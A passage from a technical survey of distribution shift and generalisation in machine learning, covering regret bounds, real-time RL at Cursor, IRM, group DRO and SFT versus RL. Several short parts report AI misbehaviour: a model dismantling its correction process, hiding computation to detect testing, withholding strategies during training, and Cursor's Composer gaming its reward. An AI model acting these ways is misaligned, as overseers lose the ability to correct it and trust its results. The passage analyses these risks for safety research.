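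He thought they would matter most in systems that optimise strongly. Suppose a learned scoring function wrongly gives the highest score to one plan in a million. Anyone who checks a few plans at random will almost certainly miss the error. A system that searches ten million plans for the best score will find about ten of the bad ones, and may well choose one.

Christiano replied that developers can retrain a system on the strange inputs it generates, and repeat this until the system stabilises. He guessed that adversarial examples persist because a network needs more capacity and data to classify every altered image correctly than to classify most of them. With enough of both, training on altered images would probably solve the problem.

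He also did not think a model had to match the intended behaviour exactly. It only had to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, and it could leave a very wide margin around those. But he agreed that a few errors could be fatal, for example if a model responded to a shift by dismantling the process meant to correct it.

Christiano's answer allows for squiggles, as long as they are easy enough to correct. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned about failures that retraining would come too late to fix, and these failures also make ρ large in the low-stakes bound.

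Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much work each new generation of AI would require. Christiano compared safety methods to a cryptography library, which takes effort to get right but then needs little more to work at higher security settings. Yudkowsky expected long struggles with unreliable software, and said that if Christiano were right, generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that train against each other) would have become stable within six months of their invention. Christiano answered that their inventor had them working the night he invented them, and that their later instability was to be expected on paper.

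Christiano put the probability that alignment scales well at more than one in three. He understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that there was a more than 90% chance that it does not. Both figures concern alignment methods in general, not just squiggles. Christiano added that even if he lost this argument completely, he would still disagree with Yudkowsky's institute about what to do.

To guard against rare disasters, Christiano proposed training a second system to search for inputs on which the first would behave dangerously. The searcher needs to do well only on average, because it can try again. If it misses a dangerous input 10% of the time and its misses are independent, it will miss the same input three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. A critic in the discussion worried about a model that devoted a small, well-hidden part of its computation to detecting whether it was being tested.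 Christiano hoped the searcher would have advantages over such a model, including access to the model's internal workings.

Another critic questioned whether the harm from separate decisions simply adds up. If three models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always do, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time. A single wrong character can also crash an otherwise good program.

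### The training signal has to generalise

Retraining shifts some of the difficulty from the model to whatever scores its decisions. One reader of Christiano's low-stakes argument objected that the training signal must then do all the generalising that the model no longer has to do. If a new kind of refund fraud appears and the staff who review decisions don't recognise it, retraining will teach the model to approve the fraudulent claims. The model's regret will still be low, because regret is calculated from the reviewers' scores.

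Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety argument on Christiano's bound and add a term for errors that remain after training:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the largest share of decisions that the trained system gets wrong. The second term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision doesn't fall as T increases. If ε′ is 1% and each error costs £20, this term adds an average of 20p per decision.

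One proposed example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Two models debate each answer, a simulated human judge decides who won, and the system keeps training this way while in use. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developers then reset everything. The aim is for serious sabotage to require more bad actions than the error rate allows in one session.

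Buhl and colleagues say this argument is not yet strong. It assumes that the judge is reliable and that the models don't avoid using some strategies during training to keep those strategies from being reinforced. It fails if a few errors can do great harm, because retraining then comes too late. They suggest that developers might instead train on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

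The company Cursor makes a programming tool with a model called Tab, which suggests the user's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor retrains Tab on which suggestions users accept and releases new versions throughout the day. It reported that after one round of retraining, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. They turn users' responses into rewards, update all the weights, check the new version on a set of tests and release it. A full cycle takes about five hours. When they compared versions on real users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

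The stakes here are fairly low, since people can reject a bad edit, but the reward still went wrong twice. Cursor's staff originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks Composer would probably have failed, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Staff fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

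In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward function. More data under the old reward would have made both problems worse. In both cases people had to change the objective because of what happened in use, which a strictly fixed loss does not allow.

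Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulated test. This is plausible when users notice a problem within an hour, as they usually do with a bad edit. The argument is less reassuring for errors that users can't see.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to new, unlabelled inputs, has to use a different loss. The usual choice is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

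H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the possible classes, and p is the probability the model gives to each. With two classes, a 60% prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99% prediction has an entropy of 0.06. These values don't depend on which class is right, so training rewards confident predictions even when they are wrong.

That is why the five runs that Shamsi and colleagues compared could end with nearly the same entropy but accuracies up to 12 percentage points apart. To address this, they keep several adapted versions of the normalisation layers, a small part of the network, and average the versions' predictions. An extra term in the loss pushes the versions apart so that they don't all make the same mistake. This improved on earlier methods by 3–4% when the test mixed several kinds of image damage, by 2–3% when images arrived one at a time, and by 1–2.5% when the mix of classes changed.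 These gains are useful but much smaller than the spread between the five runs, which was seen with a single kind of blur.

### Learning continually from experience

Continual learning can keep the original loss and update the weights as new examples arrive, but the simplest version often fails. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Javed explains that updating a whole network on one new example can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids this by training on large batches from many users, but a robot or a personal assistant usually has only its own stream of experience.

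Forgetting is also a problem for Christiano's argument. A regret bound limits errors only on the inputs that arrive, so a model could lose an old skill without adding to its regret until somebody needs that skill again.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those sizes, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. His group's continual backpropagation algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network started with. These changes affect how the network learns but not the loss function. Javed thinks the methods could work for language models, but that developers would have to train such models from scratch. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop the methods, which are still only planned for large models.

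### Looking things up and asking for help

A model can also respond to an unfamiliar case by gathering information, without changing its weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that some failures require this. Adjusting a model using only unlabelled questions can't give it information about an event that happened after its training, because the questions don't contain that information.

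One proposal is to use agents that diagnose why a case is unfamiliar, choose a response and check the result. An agent might search for a document, use a calculator, refer the case to a person or decline to answer. Searching and calculating don't change the loss function, but they add data to the model's input instead of its training set.

The paper reports no new experiments, and Wang and colleagues describe one of its main results, that outside resources extend what a model can handle, as true by design. The argument about missing facts is convincing for unlabelled data, but retraining on labelled examples can also supply those facts, though later. An agent must also notice that a case is unfamiliar before it looks anything up. Any check that relied on the poisonous mushroom's measurements would miss it, because those measurements are ordinary.

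Asking for help has a stronger theoretical basis. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can ask a mentor to show it the right action. They proved that, in general, an agent that asks on a share of steps that falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn online in a setting without catastrophes, an agent can ask this rarely and still approach the mentor's level of safety.

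In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where some actions are irreversible and the same situation may never recur. The agent learns from the mentor's actions, so only its data change.

Both results assume what the papers call local generalisation: the loss from using the mentor's action from one situation in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. The agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is close enough. This approach requires trusting a measure of similarity instead of distant generalisation. The mushroom example violates the assumption if the agent sees only the size and thickness of the cap.

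The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the 2025 bound on total regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Making the bound on average regret ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps when n = 1 and 10²² times as many when n = 10.

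## Tests on classifiers: shifted data and altered loss functions

Most of the practical evidence about distribution shift comes from testing trained models on shifted data. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with classifiers, whose answers are easy to score. The tests measure how much accuracy a model loses under a shift and whether training with a different loss function recovers any of it.

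### How researchers build a shifted test

A shift benchmark pairs a test set from the same source as the training data with test sets that differ in some known way. PACS, a popular benchmark, contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles. Researchers train a classifier on three styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each style. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a classifier trained this way by ERM, with most of the network frozen, got 93.2% of photographs right, 66.0% of paintings, 51.8% of cartoons and 37.6% of sketches.

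*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift that such tests can contain. In a diversity shift, the inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, but the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. PACS mainly tests this kind. In a correlation shift, a feature that correlated with the answer in training no longer does. A skin-cancer classifier that relies on surgeons' ink marks would face a correlation shift at a clinic where nobody draws them.

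### Accuracy on the line

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set meant to match the original. They followed the original ImageNet procedure, collecting 10,000 photographs from Flickr and asking online workers which ones showed the right object. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 76.1% to 63.3%.

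The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how much workers agreed on the new photographs. It averaged about 12 points when the new photographs had the same pattern of worker agreement as the old ones, but was only about 3 points when at least 70% of workers had to agree on each photograph. On the photographs with the most agreement, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one, while the much later PNASNet scored 82.9% and 72.2%. On a graph of new accuracy against old, the classifiers lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1.1. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other shifts, but a much weaker relation for some, including tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital. D'Amour and colleagues'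 copies of ResNet-50 also broke the pattern, since their accuracy was nearly equal on ordinary images but differed on damaged ones.

Where the line holds, a developer can pick the best model for a shifted setting by its accuracy on unshifted data. But each shift has its own line, so the developer can't predict how much accuracy the model will lose without first collecting labelled data from the shifted setting.

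Taori and colleagues (2020) used the line to define a measure called effective robustness:

Effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted by the line

The line predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard test. If it predicts 64% and the model scores 70%, the model's effective robustness is 6 points. A model that improves on both tests, but only as much as the line predicts, gains no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most training techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy.

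### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was far above the line. It was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a loss that is low when the model matches each image to its own caption rather than to the others in the same batch. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled ImageNet photographs. The table compares a CLIP model with a standard classifier that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

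| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that had fooled an older classifier | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because that test contains only photographs that a similar ResNet had misclassified. When OpenAI fitted a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

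CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its loss, the size and variety of its data, and its use of language in training and testing. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang and colleagues (2022) separated these possible causes of its robustness. They recovered the original Flickr text for over 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on them. These models used CLIP's loss and learned from language, but they were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. They also removed language from training on a varied set of Flickr photographs, and the robustness remained. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training data was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

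Varied data can help in two ways, though. The model may learn features that work in new styles, or the training data may include those styles. Sketches are outside ImageNet's training distribution, for example, but the internet is full of captioned sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained CLIP models on web images filtered to include only natural photographs, and found that examples of the test styles in the training data accounted for a large part of CLIP's performance. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds that the styles in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data contained similar images. CLIP's scores are therefore good evidence that broad data helps, but weaker evidence that CLIP can handle inputs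 unlike any in that data.

### Tables, pictures and physics in 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy under shift, by amounts that vary greatly with the test.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that make predictions from tables of data by learning in context from labelled rows in their input. One task was to predict who votes in American elections, with labelled rows from outside the South and shifted test data from the South. Another was to predict raised lead levels in children's blood, with a shift in household poverty. The third task concerned the repayment of home loans, with a change in the shares of the two outcomes.

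Loza and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under shift, AUC fell least on voting, by 0.003, and most on lead levels, by 0.060. Models that scored higher on ordinary data also tended to score higher on shifted data, as the ImageNet classifiers did.

These losses are small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Under pure label shift, the ranking stays as good as before even if the model's probabilities are now wrong. The ordinary test for home loans also had only 278 rows, so an AUC near 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.03. The comparison between pretraining on real and synthetic data is unreliable too, because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two TabFM was pretrained on.

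Performance fell much more for models that answer questions about pictures. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether an image contained a given object, such as a car or a person. They also asked the reverse question, so that always answering "yes" would score only 50%. They classed an image-object pair as hard if two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both gave the match a low score, which often happened when the object was in the background or had an unusual form.

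| Model | Ordinary pairs | One older model scored the pair poorly | Both scored it poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard pairs to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78.1%. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

It is unclear how much of this drop is due to distribution shift. A small, half-hidden car is hard to find even if training included thousands of them, and pairs chosen because two models handle them badly will tend to be hard for other models too. Lin and colleagues can't inspect the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, so they infer that the pairs are out of distribution for those models because accuracy falls about as much as it does for open models. The benchmark does show that a model can reliably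 recognise an object in typical pictures and still often miss it in others.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, simulated their data, so they could control the shift exactly. Their models were forecasters rather than classifiers. Each model took five frames of a simulated physical process, such as a spreading wave, as input and predicted the next ten. They varied the complexity of the starting state and the time between frames but kept the physical law the same. They made 60,000 measurements across five network designs, eight processes and many combinations of training and test settings.

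When the time between frames was outside the training range, errors averaged 4.3 to 5.0 times those in familiar settings, depending on the mix of training data. The median for the balanced mix was only 1.9. The average is high because some models had tiny errors in familiar settings, so even a modest error elsewhere was a large multiple. For waves, the typical multiple was about nine.

Training on more complex simulations reduced the average error from 0.436 to 0.424 for unfamiliar frame spacings and from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar settings, so the relative gap grew. Pretraining didn't reliably help either. In 37.5% of the pairings of network design and physical process, the pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch.

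### Losses that use several environments

ERM pools all the training data without regard to where each example came from. Some other fixed losses use that information to discourage shortcuts.

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides the model into a part Φ that turns the input into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into an answer. Let R_e be the expected loss in training environment e, such as one hospital. IRM then chooses Φ and w to

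minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

A shortcut's reliability varies between environments, so the best way to use it varies too. If a feature causes or defines the answer, the best classifier based on it should be the same in every environment.

Checking this condition exactly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how quickly each environment's loss changes as w changes:

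minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, and the training objective adds a penalty scaled by the constant λ.

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses handwritten digits. The target is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the targets are flipped, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly still predicts the target only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the target 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

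A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training, with an average log loss of 0.42. One that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, with a log loss of 0.56. ERM therefore favours colour, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

Shape meets IRM's condition because the best probability to attach to it is 75% in both environments, while colour fails because its best probability is 80% in one and 90% in the other. In the penalised version, the two environments' losses add up to 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, but the penalty adds about 0.015·λ for colour and nothing for shape. When λ is above about 20, shape has a lower total than any classifier that uses colour alone.

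| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is a little above 85%, presumably because the network memorised some images. IRM's result shows that changing the loss can stop a model from relying on a shortcut without anyone identifying the shortcut. However, someone had to supply two environments in which colour's reliability differed. If colour had been 85% reliable in both, it would also have met IRM's condition.

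Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, aims at the worst case instead. It divides the training data into groups and chooses the weights θ that

minimise the largest value of E[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) | group g ] over all groups g

Whether colour or shape does better in its worst group depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training environments in the digits example, a colour classifier is right 80% of the time in its worse group and beats a shape classifier. If they are the four combinations of target and colour, the colour classifier is always wrong in two of them, while the shape classifier is right 75% of the time in all four. Forming those four groups requires knowing that colour is the shortcut.

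Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training data were men. With ordinary settings, ERM classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% in its worst group. Group DRO also scored 41.1% in its worst group, because both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so are the largest loss and the average loss, and it makes little difference which one is minimised.

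Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer memorise the rare cases. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ERM. The new objective therefore worked only with a different inductive bias.

### Carefully tuned ERM

By 2020 there were many methods of this kind, and papers often compared a new method with old or poorly tuned results for ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a common test on seven image datasets. Every method had the same network, data augmentation and tuning budget. ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy, IRM 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features from different environments statistically similar, averaged 67.5%.

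DomainBed includes a version of the coloured digits, with each of three environments serving as the test in turn. ERM averaged 51.5% and IRM 52.0%, so IRM's advantage had almost vanished. This was because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings such as λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where a model that uses colour scores higher than one that uses shape. When they chose settings using labelled data from the test environment instead, ERM averaged 57.8% and IRM 67.7%. Even with a loss designed to avoid shortcuts, selecting a model on ordinary validation data can favour one that uses them.

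*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) gives further, theoretical reasons why IRM can fail. In a linear problem with d shortcut features and d or fewer training environments, a classifier that uses shortcuts can meet IRM's condition and have a lower loss than one that avoids them. The digits have one shortcut and two environments, which is enough to avoid this problem. But a photograph may contain hundreds of shortcuts, and few datasets have hundreds of environments. The paper also proves that a nonlinear model can come very close to meeting the condition in training and still behave like ERM on test data that differ enough from the training environments.

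The type of shift also matters. IRM is meant for correlation shifts, while most of DomainBed's datasets, like PACS, contain mainly diversity shifts. When the test images are sketches and the training data contain none, the network may lack good features for sketches, a problem IRM does not address.

Comparisons since 2025 have not overturned these findings for IRM. With the frozen network described above, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports an average accuracy of 62.2% on PACS for both ERM and IRM. IRM was 0.2 points better than ERM on a second dataset and 0.4 points worse on a third. The paper's own method improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Because the network is frozen, all the methods start from the same features, which makes this a fairly clean comparison of objectives.

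Other methods do somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, which steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. GMoE, which changes the design of the network, scored highest at 87.3% but was slightly behind ERM on sketches. ERM's average is over 21 points higher here than in the frozen set-up, a much larger difference than any between the losses.

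*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the DomainBed approach to models that combine inputs such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks and used the same tuning procedure for every method. They also trained models directly on data from the target environment to give a practical upper limit on performance.

| Task | ERM | Best special method | Trained on target data |
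|---|---|---|---|
| Actions filmed in kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment task but not the 8-point gain on motor faults. However, each task might need a different method, and developers would have to know which one. MBCD was the best method on the kitchen videos and the worst on motor faults, where it fell below ERM. Some of the special methods also change more than the loss, for example by training on extra puzzles or averaging several versions of the weights.

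Small gains also need fair comparisons. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats DomainBed's warning that many claimed improvements can disappear when methods are compared using matched procedures. It therefore compares its method with new ERM runs under the same conditions rather than with published figures.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

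Another way to limit the damage is to detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person. This is a different task from generalising, and a model can do one well and the other badly. A classifier that generalises well should label a cartoon cat "cat". Tests of detection usually use pictures of objects outside the classifier's classes, so no label would be correct and the right response is to flag the picture.

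Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained the same small network with log loss and three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a central point for its class, triplet loss brings images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, and average-precision loss ranks members of a class above non-members. The table shows the results for classifiers with 200 ImageNet classes. AUC is the chance that the detector gives an unfamiliar image a higher novelty score than a familiar one.

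| Loss | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUC, similar new objects | AUC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Average precision | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

On a simpler dataset with ten classes, the average-precision and triplet losses were better at detection than log loss, but by at most 1.4 points. Genç and colleagues conclude that log loss is the most reliable default of the four. Their results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because they paired each loss with a scoring rule suited to it. Triplet models used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used the predicted probabilities.

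The rest of the training recipe also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2%, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Techniques such as blending pairs of training images improve accuracy but can make the network's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike.

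No detector was best for every recipe. The pairing of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in the results, and the type of unfamiliar image explained 34%. A developer who picks a detector because it did well with the standard ResNet-50 may therefore get poor results with a more accurate version of the same network.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors respond to unfamiliar images or just to difficult ones. The simplest detector flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Its AUC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones was 90.7% when the classifier got the familiar ones right, but only 67.7% when it got them wrong. A detector called GRAM, which checks for unusual patterns inside the network, scored 89.7% in both cases, but it was no better than chance at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. A system that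 has to guard against both unfamiliar images and classification mistakes may therefore need two detectors.

### Shifts that nobody thought to build

A benchmark can reveal failures its designers did not expect, but only under the shifts they chose to include. Using an algorithm to find difficult shifts makes the test less dependent on those choices. Dimitriadis and colleagues used an evolutionary search on tables of numbers, such as house prices. The search removed a connected region of inputs from the training data and adjusted that region to make predictions inside it as bad as possible.

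They used the results to compare LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves. They scored both by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. When the test moved into the region missing from the training data, the curve model's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average across 22 datasets. It fell less on 18 of them, but two extreme cases account for over half of the total advantage, and the median difference was 0.12. The curve model probably did better because of its inductive bias, since a smooth curve can continue a trend across a gap, while trees tend to predict a constant value there.

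Dimitriadis and colleagues left out 13 datasets because neither model could predict anything useful in the missing region, so the comparison provides little evidence about the hardest shifts. The search also covered only gaps among existing inputs and kept the rule that links inputs to answers, so it could not have produced new kinds of input or changed what the answers mean.

Another approach treats environments as random draws from a common source. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses the model with the lowest loss at a given quantile of environments. If the quantile is 90%, for example, the model's loss should be no higher than its value at that quantile in about nine out of ten new environments. The method outperformed ERM and most other methods on DomainBed's datasets, though the paper also warns that comparing methods only by their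 average scores can mislead.

If the assumption holds, a good record is evidence about untested environments. Suppose a model chosen beforehand passes a test in each of 20 randomly chosen hospitals. With 95% confidence, it would fail in at most 14% of all hospitals in the same population. With four hospitals, the limit would be 53%, and the standard image benchmarks often have only four environments. The calculation doesn't require predicting how the untested hospitals differ.

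It requires the next environment to come from the same population. A scanner that no hospital owned at the time of testing is outside that population, and adding data from more existing hospitals would not change that. For such a shift, developers have to rely on an argument about which features will stay the same, or label a sample of images from the new scanner once it arrives.

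## Tests on language models: imitation against reward training

Tests on classifiers mostly compare one supervised loss with another. With language models, researchers can also compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. If SFT does worse under distribution shift, its objective may be the cause. But the data may also be the cause, because SFT trains on example answers while reinforcement learning trains on answers the model generates itself.

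### Cards and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model both ways and then changed the rules of its tasks. In one card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. With a king, a 4, a 3 and a 2, the model could answer 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 under the training rule, but needed an answer such as 13 + 4 × 2 + 3 under the new one.

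In a navigation task, the model followed a route through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required turns such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues started with some SFT on Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct, both under the changed rules.

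| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was the same when the rules stayed fixed and only the images changed. Reinforcement learning on black suits raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

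These results seem to fit Sutton's argument about the limits of pure imitation, but reinforcement learning also needed imitation to get started. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT on the card game, every run failed because the model produced rambling answers that the reward function could not score. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that too much SFT had already overfitted to the training rule.

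The gains on cards were small and depended on letting the model try again after feedback from a checking program. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the changed rule by 6.0 percentage points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 with one attempt.

### A reward hidden in the log loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose an explanation that blames the loss. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and changes the weights in the direction

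E[ r(x, y) · ∇log p(y|x) ], with y drawn from the model

Here r is the reward, and ∇log p(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises the log probability of y fastest. SFT has an example answer y* and moves in the direction ∇log p(y*|x). We can rewrite this as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log p(y*|x) = E[ 1/p(y|x) · (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0) · ∇log p(y|x) ]

Every answer except y* contributes zero. The model produces y* with probability p(y*|x), which cancels the 1/p and leaves the left-hand side. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for copying the example exactly and 0 for anything else, except that it multiplies this reward by 1/p. The multiplier is 2 when the example answer has probability 0.5 and 100 when it has probability 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that unlikely answers therefore dominate training, which makes it unstable and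 leads the model to overfit them.

Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the multiplier by weighting the log loss of each token by the token's current probability:

Loss = −Σ [pₜ] · log pₜ

The square brackets mean that the gradient calculation treats that copy of pₜ as a constant. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems and compared average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

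| Model | Before | SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On some of the harder tests, SFT made the models worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a 2024 competition fell from 6.7% to 2.5% with SFT but rose to 8.6% with dynamic fine-tuning. But training and testing both used mathematics problems, so the shift was milder than a change of rules.

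The two losses had the same training data, so these results are good evidence that the loss matters, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The derivation concerns whole answers, but only the token-by-token version worked well. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers by their probability, the smallest Qwen model scored 15.8%, slightly below its score before training. The probability of a whole answer is too small to be a useful weight. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion.

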